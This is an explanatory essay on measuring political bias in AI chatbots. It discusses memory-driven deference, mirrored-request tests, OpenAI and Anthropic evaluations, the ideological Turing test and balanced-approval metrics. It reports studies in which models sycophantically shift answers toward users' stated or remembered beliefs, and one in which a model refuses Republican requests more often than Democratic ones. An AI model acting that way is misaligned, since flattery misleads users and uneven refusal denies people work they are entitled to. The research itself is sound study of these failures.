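Many chatbots condense old conversations into short notes about the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models such notes and then asked questions whose answers should not depend on them. The median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs or traits in about 97% of cases, and the average for ideological beliefs was 92.8%. GPT-5.2 deferred least, at 59% overall. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases likely to cause failures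 and counted a case as failed if any of three answers deferred to the user.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found the same tendency with scientific, medical and moral misconceptions. Models with memory systems sided with the user up to 40% more often than models given the conversation itself, probably because the memory notes recorded the user's mistake but left out the correction that followed.

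When Pulipaka and colleagues removed all memories except those that closely resembled the question, the average rate of deference fell from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed to properly use helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%.

### Bias or a reasonable response

People who begin a question with "As a conservative Republican" have chosen to mention their politics, and may want an answer that suits them. Many of the Pew questions concern values, so a model that changes its answer isn't necessarily abandoning a correct one. The US executive order allows judgments "prompted by" the user, and speakers routinely adjust to their audience. Some experiments come close to asking the model to adjust. Fu and colleagues, for example, told the model that it was writing for a user with the background described.

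A model may read the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think this explains only part of the shift, because the models named a preferred answer even for an asker who had stated no politics. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) separates the two possibilities by telling models either "I am" or "You are" a particular German politician. All six models moved toward that politician's party even with "I am", which gives the model no role to play.

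On the other reading, the shift is a failure because both askers wanted "your view", meaning the model's. If that view changes to match theirs, each gets what looks like independent confirmation of what they already believed, and the two come away with opposite impressions of the model's position.

The second reading is more convincing where the user has given the model little reason to adapt. Someone who writes "the Kiev regime" may just have picked up the phrase. If a conservative states a left-wing opinion and gets a more conservative answer, that answer reflects a stereotype and isn't tailored to the user. Jain and colleagues suggest that partly mirroring a user's perspective may help in personal advice but is inappropriate in political discussion, where they want models to recognise users' views and also introduce others.

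The "prompted by" defence is weakest when the assistant draws on memory of earlier chats. A user who mentioned in March that they were volunteering for a Republican candidate has not asked for a conservative account of the minimum wage in June, and may not know that the earlier chat is affecting the answer.

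## Comparing answers to mirrored requests

Asker invariance covers people who ask the same question. When users make opposite requests, such as essays for and against a $15 minimum wage, mirror symmetry requires the AI to help each of them equally well.

### The neutrality axiom

Voting theory has an exact version of this requirement. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May set out the conditions that single out majority rule among all the ways a group can choose between two options. Write each voter's ballot $D_i$ as 1 for option A, −1 for option B and 0 for indifference. A voting rule $f$ turns the ballots into 1 if A wins, −1 if B wins and 0 for a tie. The rule is neutral if

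$$f(-D_1, \dots, -D_n) = -f(D_1, \dots, D_n)$$

A voting rule is neutral if the result switches whenever every voter switches sides. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority to change a law is not neutral, because 60 of 100 voters can keep the law but can't change it.

May also required anonymity, which means that it doesn't matter who cast which ballot. Anonymity resembles asker invariance, because swapping the people changes nothing, while neutrality resembles mirror symmetry, because swapping the options swaps the result. A dictatorship, where one voter decides everything, is neutral but not anonymous. A rule under which A always wins is anonymous but not neutral, like a chatbot that gives everyone the same one-sided view. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result, meets both conditions and lets a single voter's change of mind break a tie.

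Neutrality allows one option to do better than the other. A can win by 70 votes to 30, as long as B would have won with the same 70 votes.

For a chatbot, the exact counterpart would be that the answer to a mirrored request is the original answer with the sides swapped. No sensible essay could meet this standard. "Cashiers would earn more" is a fair point in favour of raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15, but it is false as a point in favour of leaving the wage alone. Testers therefore compare scores. If $M(r)$ is the chatbot's answer to request $r$, $r'$ is the mirrored request and $s$ is a grader's score for quality, the requirement becomes

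$$s(M(r)) \approx s(M(r'))$$

The case for this requirement is mostly about how well a model serves its users. Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments. People also use chatbots to write speeches and letters to newspapers. If a popular chatbot writes better ones for one side, that side gains an advantage in public debate that readers can't trace to the chatbot.

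### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's Paired Prompts evaluation, published in November 2025, applies mirror symmetry to 1,350 pairs of requests. They cover 150 topics and nine types of task, which works out at one pair for every combination. In some tasks the user wants a persuasive essay or a funny story, and in others an evaluation of the evidence or the model's own opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

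- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, either in caveats or by presenting its arguments
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help

A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness.

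| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as about equally even-handed. It ran the Claude models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably change the results. GPT-5 might therefore have scored higher with suitable instructions, although Gemini scored highest without any.

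It isn't obvious how often answers should include opposing perspectives. Someone who wants a persuasive essay may not want the other side's arguments in it, but someone who wants the evidence evaluated probably does.

The even-handedness score also doesn't show which side got the worse answer. If 95% is a share of pairs, about 68 of the 1,350 pairs failed. The score would be the same whether conservatives got the weaker answer in all 68 or in half of them. Chance alone could produce many such failures. A model with no lean that wrote a thin answer 3% of the time would give exactly one thin answer in nearly 6% of pairs, and so would score about 94%.

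Scores rose during 2026. In April, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. In October, the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which would leave only about 14 failures on the original 1,350 pairs. But The Stochastic Parrot checked five Anthropic pages and found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the October result.

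The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 mirrored pairs, with graders from other companies. One grader passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while another passed each model on 35. With so few pairs, the margins of error run from 82% to 100%, which is too wide to confirm or contradict a score of 99%. The asymmetry was clearer in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In ten repeats of a request for an email to a neighbour, Luna declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. If Luna were equally likely to decline either version, a gap at least that large would occur about 2% of the time.

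### Grading the minimum-wage pair

Suppose a model writes one essay for a $15 minimum wage and one against it. Each is 600 words long and cites four studies of similar quality. The essay in favour contains one caveat, that some small firms may struggle. The essay against contains five and ends with a warning that many economists disagree.

The essays match in length and evidence. Whether the pair passes depends on how much weight the grader gives to persuasiveness, and graders differ on this. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was noticeably more persuasive or clearer than the other, or in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex. Claude failed such pairs. The two graders' even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4, so its 66% score probably depends more on the choice of grader than the other models' scores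 do.

The opposing-perspectives measure wouldn't reveal the problem, because both essays acknowledge the other side. If the essay in favour had no caveats, the model would score 50% on this pair. A model that always added caveats to conservative essays and never to progressive ones would score 50% overall, the same as a model that added them to both essays on half the topics.

Reporting the rate for each side separately can reveal a difference that a pooled rate hides. Suppose 20% of a model's essays for progressive positions contain caveats, compared with 60% of its essays for conservative ones. With equal numbers of each, the pooled rate is 40%, which looks unremarkable. But a judge who knew only whether an essay had caveats would have an advantage of 0.40 in guessing which side it argued for.

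A grader may also lean left or right. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tested three grading models on a clearly left-leaning answer, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The graders separated left from right but placed the balanced answer left of centre. This result rests on a single balanced text, which may itself have leaned slightly left. But if graders do lean left, two essays with equal scores may not be equally good.

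Paired Prompts also tests only one reply to one short request. Khetan and Khetan tested eight models in role-play scenarios where the pressure to take a side increased over four stages. The models' commitment to a position averaged 4.47 out of 5, compared with 3.08 when they answered a direct political question. Their political lean hardly changed between stages. A model may therefore take a firmer stand late in a conversation than a test of single replies would suggest.

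### OpenAI's charged and neutral prompts

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that looks similar but mostly measures something else. It uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics: one neutral, one slightly liberal, one slightly conservative, and two emotionally charged, one from each side. On immigration, the charged conservative prompt begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one contains the phrase "racist border militarization".

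GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, grades each response from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | What the model does |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Echoes and amplifies the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presents a political opinion as its own |
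| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasises one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't requested just one |
| Political refusal | Declines a political question without a valid reason |

OpenAI's grader scores each answer separately, whereas Anthropic's compares two answers. OpenAI then checks whether the scores change with the slant of the prompt, on the principle that a model may match a user's tone but not change its reasoning, coverage or facts. This check is closer to asker invariance than to mirror symmetry. OpenAI's measure of asymmetric coverage excludes requests for a one-sided explanation, so it would not penalise a model that wrote a good essay for one side and a poor one for the other.

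OpenAI found little bias on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. The two GPT-5 models it tested scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models, of which o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107) scored worst. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

Charged liberal prompts shifted the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. This could mean that liberals can sway the models more easily, or that OpenAI made the liberal prompts stronger than the conservative ones.

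OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. The sample covers all topics, and OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. If 5.75% of responses were political, the share Anthropic found among Claude's US conversations, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in about one political response in 575. That rate is still low, but it depends on the same grader and five definitions.

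### The Washington Post's short answers

Journalists have also tested individual answers. For the Washington Post, Schaul asked models more than two dozen questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford designed. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had another model classify the answers. That model's labels matched the reporter's 98% of the time.

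OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. For example, it endorsed abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to the technology site The Decoder. Even Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab describes as built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

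OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they could not reproduce the results, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit probably pushed some models into choosing a side. But Gemini usually fitted in both sides under the same limit, and a lack of space doesn't explain why the chosen side was so often the left.

None of these questions had a mirrored partner, so the Post's results don't contradict Anthropic's scores. But they show that a high Paired Prompts score is poor evidence that a model gives balanced answers when people haven't asked for a side.

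### When the evidence is lopsided

Equal treatment can mislead when one side has much better evidence. In an extreme case, one user asks for research showing that childhood vaccines cause autism, and another asks for research showing that they don't. Large studies have found no link. Anthropic's grader checks whether the two answers have similar "strength of evidence". A model could make them match on this measure only by exaggerating the strength of poor studies for the first user or withholding good studies from the second.

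Supporters of mirror symmetry can reply that it concerns effort and engagement. A public defender owes every client the same effort, even those with much weaker cases. Similarly, a chatbot should look equally hard for good arguments on each side and report honestly what it finds.

This defends the principle well but the test only partly. A grader who sees two finished essays can't tell whether one is thin because the model made little effort or because there was little to say. Suppose experts rate the best honest essay for a proposal at 9 out of 10 and the best honest essay against it at 6. A model that writes both of these essays gets unequal scores despite equal effort, while a model that writes two essays rated 6 gets equal scores despite making less effort for the user who wanted the case in favour. Dividing each score by the best attainable one would correct this, giving 1 and 1 for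 the first model and 0.67 and 1 for the second. But someone would have to write or choose the best essays, and partisans would probably disagree about them.

The objection is also more serious for some tasks than for others. Someone who requests a persuasive essay knows it will be one-sided, so a skilful essay for a weak position misleads that person very little, although it may mislead other readers. A joke about a politician needs no evidence. But a user who asks for an evaluation of the evidence needs an answer that follows it, so equal strength is the wrong target. Anthropic's headline score averages all these tasks, which makes a difference between 95% and 99% hard to interpret, because some of the failures could be correct answers to questions where the evidence favours one side.

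May's axiom suggests a better standard for questions of evidence. In an election, the ballots determine the result, and neutrality requires the result to be reversed only when the ballots are reversed. If we treat evidence like the ballots, a neutral chatbot may conclude that one side is right, as long as the opposite evidence would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Mirrored requests reverse the question but not the evidence, so they can't test this directly.

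A tester could use invented evidence to compare how a model treats the two sides. One version of a fictional study might report that a city's higher minimum wage eliminated 2,000 jobs, and another that it added 2,000, with the same method and sample in both. If the model finds more faults in the method when the result favours conservatives, it is treating the sides differently. But a careful reader may reasonably be more sceptical of a result that conflicts with earlier research, which complicates the test.

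The objection has less force in the many political disputes that depend on values. Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers behind the Post's questions, told Schaul that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. No study can settle whether the death penalty is just, so a chatbot has no evidence-based reason to argue one side better than the other.

Developers limit balance to questions they consider open. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints" on request and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI looks for asymmetric coverage only where several "legitimate viewpoints" exist. These limits handle the vaccine case, but they also let the developer decide which questions are settled. The Post asked chatbots whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for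 resources, and Schaul reports that only Gemini offered an argument for conquest. Some readers will admire the consistency of that answer, and others will consider it false balance.

### Choosing the mirrors

May's two options mirror each other, but a political request often has several possible mirrors. The opposite of "argue for a $15 minimum wage" could be "argue against a $15 minimum wage", "argue for keeping it at $7.25" or "argue for abolishing it". Abolition is a more radical proposal than a rise to $15, so it might reasonably be harder for a model to defend. A tester who wanted a model to look biased against conservatives could choose that version, and a vendor who wanted a high score could choose an easier one.

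Swapping only the party names can still produce two requests of unequal difficulty, though it seems safer because the rest of the wording stays the same. Anthropic's published example is a pair about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The parties' policies differ in how detailed they are and how much research exists on them.

OpenAI's prompts show that supposedly mirrored requests can differ in more than political slant. On immigration, the slightly liberal prompt is about why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, while the slightly conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border. A good answer to the first explains a group's views, and a good answer to the second lists a policy's consequences. A model could therefore treat both users fairly and still give answers that differ in tone and evidence.

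Comparing a single pair also leaves out views that match neither side. With three positions, say a $15 federal minimum wage, the current federal minimum and a separate minimum for each county, there are three pairs to compare. A model could pass the comparison between the first two and still write a weak case for county minimums.

For now, the developers make these choices. Anthropic built its set from a list of common tasks and a list of topics, mostly from US politics, and gives every pair equal weight, however prominent its topic. A model that failed only on abortion and immigration could therefore score 98% or more. OpenAI took its topics from the major parties' platforms and prominent cultural issues. The US government's guidance on "testing prompt pairs" doesn't specify who should write them, so a vendor can write its own.

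Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so critics can dispute individual pairs. A tester could go further by having progressives and conservatives each write requests they would actually make, then having people from both camps rate how extreme and difficult each one is. Only requests with similar ratings would form a pair. But the score would then leave out topics on which the camps couldn't agree on a match, and those may well be the ones where users most want to know whether a chatbot is fair.

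## The ideological Turing test and approval by each side

Two mirrored essays can match in depth and evidence without giving the reasons that real supporters of either side have. In the ideological Turing test, people who hold a view judge whether an opponent can pass as one of them. For example, someone who opposes a $15 minimum wage writes the case for it, and supporters try to tell it apart from cases written by real supporters.

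### Caplan's challenge to Krugman

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan adapted it to politics in a 2011 post on Econlib. The economist Paul Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan doubted this and proposed a test. He would join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

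The bet didn't need a pass mark, but we can set one using the judge's advantage. The advantage here is the impostor's share of the votes minus the average share for a real believer, and an impostor passes if it is close to zero. Voters who guessed at random would pick each of the six people one time in six, so the advantage would be 0. If 40% of the voters picked Caplan, the five real liberals would share the other 60%, an average of 12% each, and the advantage would be 0.28.

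The advantage can also be negative, when judges find the impostor more convincing than the real believers. Caplan would then win the bet easily, but the impostor and the believers would still be distinguishable in the strict sense, because a judge who noticed the pattern could reverse every guess and beat chance.

### What passing would show

Caplan called the ability to pass the test a "genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He argued in part that if people who can explain a position correctly still reject it, that counts somewhat against the position. If almost everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing, as he believes happens with free trade, that counts in its favour. He wanted to compare people with similar backgrounds, such as scholars in the same field, since nobody should expect an economist to know political philosophy.

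Noah Smith, also an economist, objected in 2014 on the blog Noahpinion that people could pass by memorising answers. Smith's example was Austrian economics, a school that starts from the axiom that humans act. Smith could copy the standard defence of the axiom from a website, reword it and probably fool an Austrian judge, without having any idea what it means. Because an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, an impostor could learn them all. Smith compared this to the "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Smith also cited the physicist Alan Sokal, who got a nonsense article into a cultural studies journal. (A commenter replied that, by the editors' own account, they took the article because a physicist had written it, so Sokal hadn't passed as one of them.)

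Smith also complained that, because hardly anyone runs the test, telling opponents they couldn't pass it mostly pressures them to adopt the speaker's terms and premises. Adam Gurri defended the spirit of the test, and Smith added a note agreeing with all of Gurri's points. Smith still thought the idea worthwhile if it motivates people to understand their opponents.

The objection about understanding matters less for a chatbot. A user who wants the best case for a higher minimum wage needs one that its supporters would accept, whether or not the program understands economics. Caplan treats passing the test as a sign of objectivity, but this inference doesn't carry over to AI. A person who can explain a view they reject has done something impressive, because people mostly hear and repeat their own side. A language model has learned from text by people with all kinds of views, so its ability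 to reproduce their arguments is not evidence that it is objective.

### Trials in which people guess the author

Caplan soon posted an attempt to write as a conservative. A commenter on Econlib pointed out that signed pieces by well-known people aren't Turing tests, since readers already know what the author really thinks.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a blind trial with data from 2019. The researchers had 902 Democrats and Republicans write at least 100 words that began either "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers were lying. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. Writers could earn a bonus for convincing most readers, and readers could earn one for guessing correctly.

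The readers did no better than chance, even when the writer claimed to belong to their own party, so their advantage was about zero. They were no more accurate when they felt confident. Strong partisans did as well as moderate ones at both posing as the other party and spotting impostors.

A statistical model did much better than the human judges, classifying about 70% of the statements correctly, which is an advantage of about 0.4 if half of them were real. Adding the language model BERT improved the result further. The partisans who had passed with human judges therefore failed with a program. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as a judge in May 2024, on 48 statements, and it mistook even more of the false ones for real than people did. GPT-4 is old now, but the result is a reason to check an AI judge against real believers before using it in their place.

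An earlier study, Mike Yeomans's *The straw man effect* (2022), seems to contradict this one, but both are consistent with partisans imitating each other imperfectly and human judges mostly not noticing. Yeomans asked partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the US health insurance reform, and concluded that they had only a limited ability to simulate their opponents. Their imitations were usually less extreme than the genuine arguments. Politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side but not the other side. Participants were also poor at telling genuine arguments from imitations, and measuring the differences required language-processing software.

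Readers of Experimental History raised the more basic objection that the sentence "I am a Republican" would fool everybody, and that 100 vague words may not be much harder to fake. Caplan's version had an hour of questions, which would expose someone who had learned only the slogans. The problem is easy to fix when testing a chatbot, because believers can question it for as long as they like.

One reader proposed a cleverer design. A Democrat would write a statement posing as a Republican, earning $10 for each Republican who believes it and losing $10 for each Democrat who does. A second group of Democrats would get the opposite deal. If both parties have the same picture of Republicans, nobody can make money. But if Democrats have a false stereotype of Republicans, writers in the second group could profit by repeating it. The same comparison would show whether a chatbot's account of conservatives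 convinces conservatives or only people who dislike them.

The share of readers who believe an impostor also means little without the share who believe someone writing honestly. Amptoons' *Intellectual Turing Test Results* describes a small test that a blogger called Ozy ran on views about social justice. The runner-up passed as an opponent with 75% of readers, and the winner with 85%. But the runner-up's honest entry, in favour of social justice, tied for the genuine entry that readers most suspected of being fake.

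### Trials in which believers rate the arguments

Other researchers have asked believers whether they accept an argument, without asking who wrote it. In 1972 Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. As Caplan recounts on Econlib, a second group of hawks rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by hawks, and doves likewise rejected more of the dove statements written by hawks.

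Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, applied a similar method to Covid-19 vaccines, Brexit and veganism. They recruited 600 people, 100 on each side of each topic. Everyone gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with each reason on a seven-point scale, without knowing which side the writer was on. A reason written by an opponent of a position passed if a supporter rated it at least as high as supporters' average rating of one another's reasons, rounded to the nearest point.

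The pass rate was 54% for both sides on vaccines, about 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. Believers don't rate all of their own side's reasons above average either, so 54% isn't necessarily a poor result. The average ratings are easier to interpret. In all six comparisons, believers agreed less with the imitations than with the genuine reasons, by 0.03 to 0.75 points. The largest gap was among vaccine supporters, who gave opponents' imitations of pro-vaccine reasons an average of 5.21 and their own side's reasons 5.96.

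Brand and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, under which a reason passed if a believer chose "agree" or "strongly agree". By this rule non-vegans passed 71% of the time and vegans only 32%. Vegans scored lower because non-vegans didn't much agree with one another's reasons either, giving them an average of 4.49, just above "neither agree nor disagree". Once the researchers allowed for this, both groups passed 71% of the time. Someone who asks conservatives and progressives to rate a chatbot's account of their views, but not accounts by their own side, could likewise blame the chatbot for low ratings that people would also give their own side.

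The researchers put all the texts into the first person and removed insults, so the trial measured reasons and not tone. For example, a remark about "idiots" who expect a vaccine to make them magnetic became a plain statement of that belief. A chatbot that described conservatives' reasons correctly but with contempt would pass after the same editing.

The results only weakly support Caplan's claim about objectivity. On veganism, 70% of the people who passed under the simpler rule rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the rule that takes into account the believers' own ratings, the figures were 58% and 56%. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant. People who often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass.

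Any link could also arise because the exercise makes people more open-minded. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people debate or write about divisive issues. Arguing the opposite side reduced their animosity over the issue and shifted their own position.

### Three versions for AI

When people apply the ideological Turing test to AI, they may have any of three requirements in mind.

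| Version | What the judge sees | What the judge decides | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Accounts of a view by the model and by believers | Which accounts believers wrote | Believers do no better than chance |
| Recognition | The model's account of the judge's own view | Whether it states that view well | Believers accept it |
| Unidentifiable speaker | The model's answers in its own voice | Whether the speaker is conservative or liberal | Nobody can tell |

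Anthropic wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views in ways that the side "would recognize and support". Unlike Caplan's challenge, this recognition version doesn't require Claude to pose as a believer, and believers may know that a chatbot wrote the account. Anthropic has also trained Claude to be an unidentifiable speaker, answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

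These versions can conflict. For example, a chatbot could write a polished summary of the case for a $15 minimum wage, with a section on each major study. Supporters might endorse every word but know at once that no ordinary supporter wrote it, so it would pass recognition and fail imitation. A rambling message about a greedy boss, with a spelling mistake and a weak argument, could pass as a supporter's own work, but most supporters would reject it as a statement of their case. Because both texts make their side obvious, the third version makes sense only for what the model says when it speaks for itself. A model that declined every political question would be impossible to place, but it would give believers no account of their view to recognise.

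A chatbot can pass an imitation or recognition test for one side without being even-handed. Suppose progressives accept 90% of its accounts of their views and conservatives accept 60%. The chatbot could be describing conservative views less well, or conservatives could be harder to please. Ratings of accounts written by real progressives and conservatives would help to separate the two explanations, as the ratings by non-vegans did.

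Developers also have reasons to avoid perfect imitation. Someone could use a model that passes for an ordinary voter in any camp to flood a public consultation with fake comments. Claude is also trained to avoid rhetoric that people could use for political advertising or propaganda. A description that each side recognizes as accurate gives users most of the benefit, since they can learn what the other side thinks without the model pretending to belong to it.

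*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reported that judges in short text chats identified GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a human persona, as the human more often than they chose the real person. This is evidence that a model can sound human, but it doesn't show that a model can state a political view accurately, or do so equally well for both sides.

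*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025), is closer to a test of the unidentifiable speaker. They asked people whether a model's answers favoured Democrats or Republicans, and people tended to see the answers as leaning left. The method relies on users, who can judge slant without a theory of bias. But perceived slant depends on the reader. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see balanced coverage as biased against them. If half of an answer's readers call it left-leaning and half call it right-leaning, it might be balanced or just confusing.

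### Maximum equal approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out another limitation of perceived slant. A refusal favours neither party, so it could score perfectly while helping nobody. The paper gives a formula for maximum equal approval, an idea Stray proposed in 2025, and tests it on thousands of people.

For an answer $y$, let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the approval it gets from the two sides of an issue, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some answers are plainly inferior, because another answer does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain after removing these form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}$. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

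$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \lvert s_1(y) - s_2(y) \rvert$$

Along the frontier, an answer can gain approval from one side only by losing some from the other. If the frontier has no jumps, and some answers on it do better with the first side and others with the second, then exactly one answer on it has equal approval from both. That answer scores best on the frontier whether the formula uses the difference between the two approval scores, their ratio or the lower of the two. A real study can test only a few answers, so the best one it finds may be some distance from the point of equal approval.

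The experiment covered 20 US policy issues that depend on values, including abortion, gun control and the $15 minimum wage. For each issue, the researchers lightly edited ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against, though they had to write a neutral question on school vouchers themselves. Five models answered all 200 questions with almost no instructions, which gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

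This produced 1,600 answers. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each and rated it in seven ways, for 208,152 ratings in all. They didn't know which model had written an answer or what instructions the model had received. Stray and colleagues call the data set PARETO. Their main measure is agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

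| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

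The researchers applied the formula to each issue separately, and the balanced answer won on 60% of them. On average, Grok's default and the balanced answer both have a gap of 0.01, but the balanced answer scores higher with both sides, so Grok's default is not on the frontier. Claude's default is on the frontier because it scores slightly higher with liberals than the balanced answer does, but its gap is 0.06. GPT's default has the largest gap of the five defaults, 0.12 in favour of liberals.

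The lean varied by issue. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the defaults did better with conservatives. Grok's average gap was small, but it had larger gaps in both directions on individual issues, doing better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation. It would count as almost perfectly neutral under a definition that compared only the averages.

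Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, though 0.60 is closer to neutral than to "agree". Answers to emotionally or politically charged questions got lower approval than answers to neutral questions.

Partisans approved of balanced answers surprisingly close to as much as answers favoring their own side. Conservatives' approval was 0.68 for the balanced answer and 0.74 for the conservative one, while liberals' was 0.69 for the balanced answer and 0.75 for the liberal one. With a difference of only 0.06, many partisans might be willing to use a balanced chatbot. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. Because each balanced answer included a paragraph for each side, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to seeing the other side at all. One participant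 wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

### GPT's one-sided answers as a recognition test

The scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are also evidence about recognition, because people on each side were rating texts that GPT-5.4 wrote as that side. The model did about equally well with both. The same texts scored below 0.5 with the opposing side, so the model was not getting approval by staying vague.

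It isn't a full recognition test, because there were no human-written versions for comparison. Real conservatives might have scored 0.70 with other conservatives, or 0.85. In the trial by Brand and colleagues, the average rating people gave their own side's reasons, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.58 among non-vegans to 0.83 among vegans. The issues and questions differed, so these figures can't serve as a benchmark for GPT, but a score of 0.74 could be excellent for one group and mediocre for another.

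The participants also rated their approval of an answer, which isn't quite the same as judging whether it states their view well. A conservative might approve of an answer because it is clear and polite but think it leaves out the best argument. To turn the study into a recognition test, the researchers could have people on each side answer the same 200 questions, mix those answers with GPT's, and ask readers whether each one states their own position well. They could also use the same set to test imitation by asking who wrote each answer.

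Party labels would be a poor way to choose judges for such a test. In PARETO, many participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the liberal-conservative divide. A Republican who supports a $15 minimum wage counts as a believer when judging the case for it. Stray and colleagues therefore sorted people by their answer on each issue, although somebody still has to choose which positions to treat as sides.

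### From "cannot tell apart" to "both accept"

Caplan's judges try to tell two sets of texts apart. In PARETO, people from both sides read the same text and say whether they approve of it. Equal approval is also a form of indistinguishability, but it applies to the readers' reactions. If 72% of liberals and 60% of conservatives approve of an answer, someone who learns only whether a reader approved has an advantage of 0.12 in guessing the reader's side. With equal approval, the advantage is zero.

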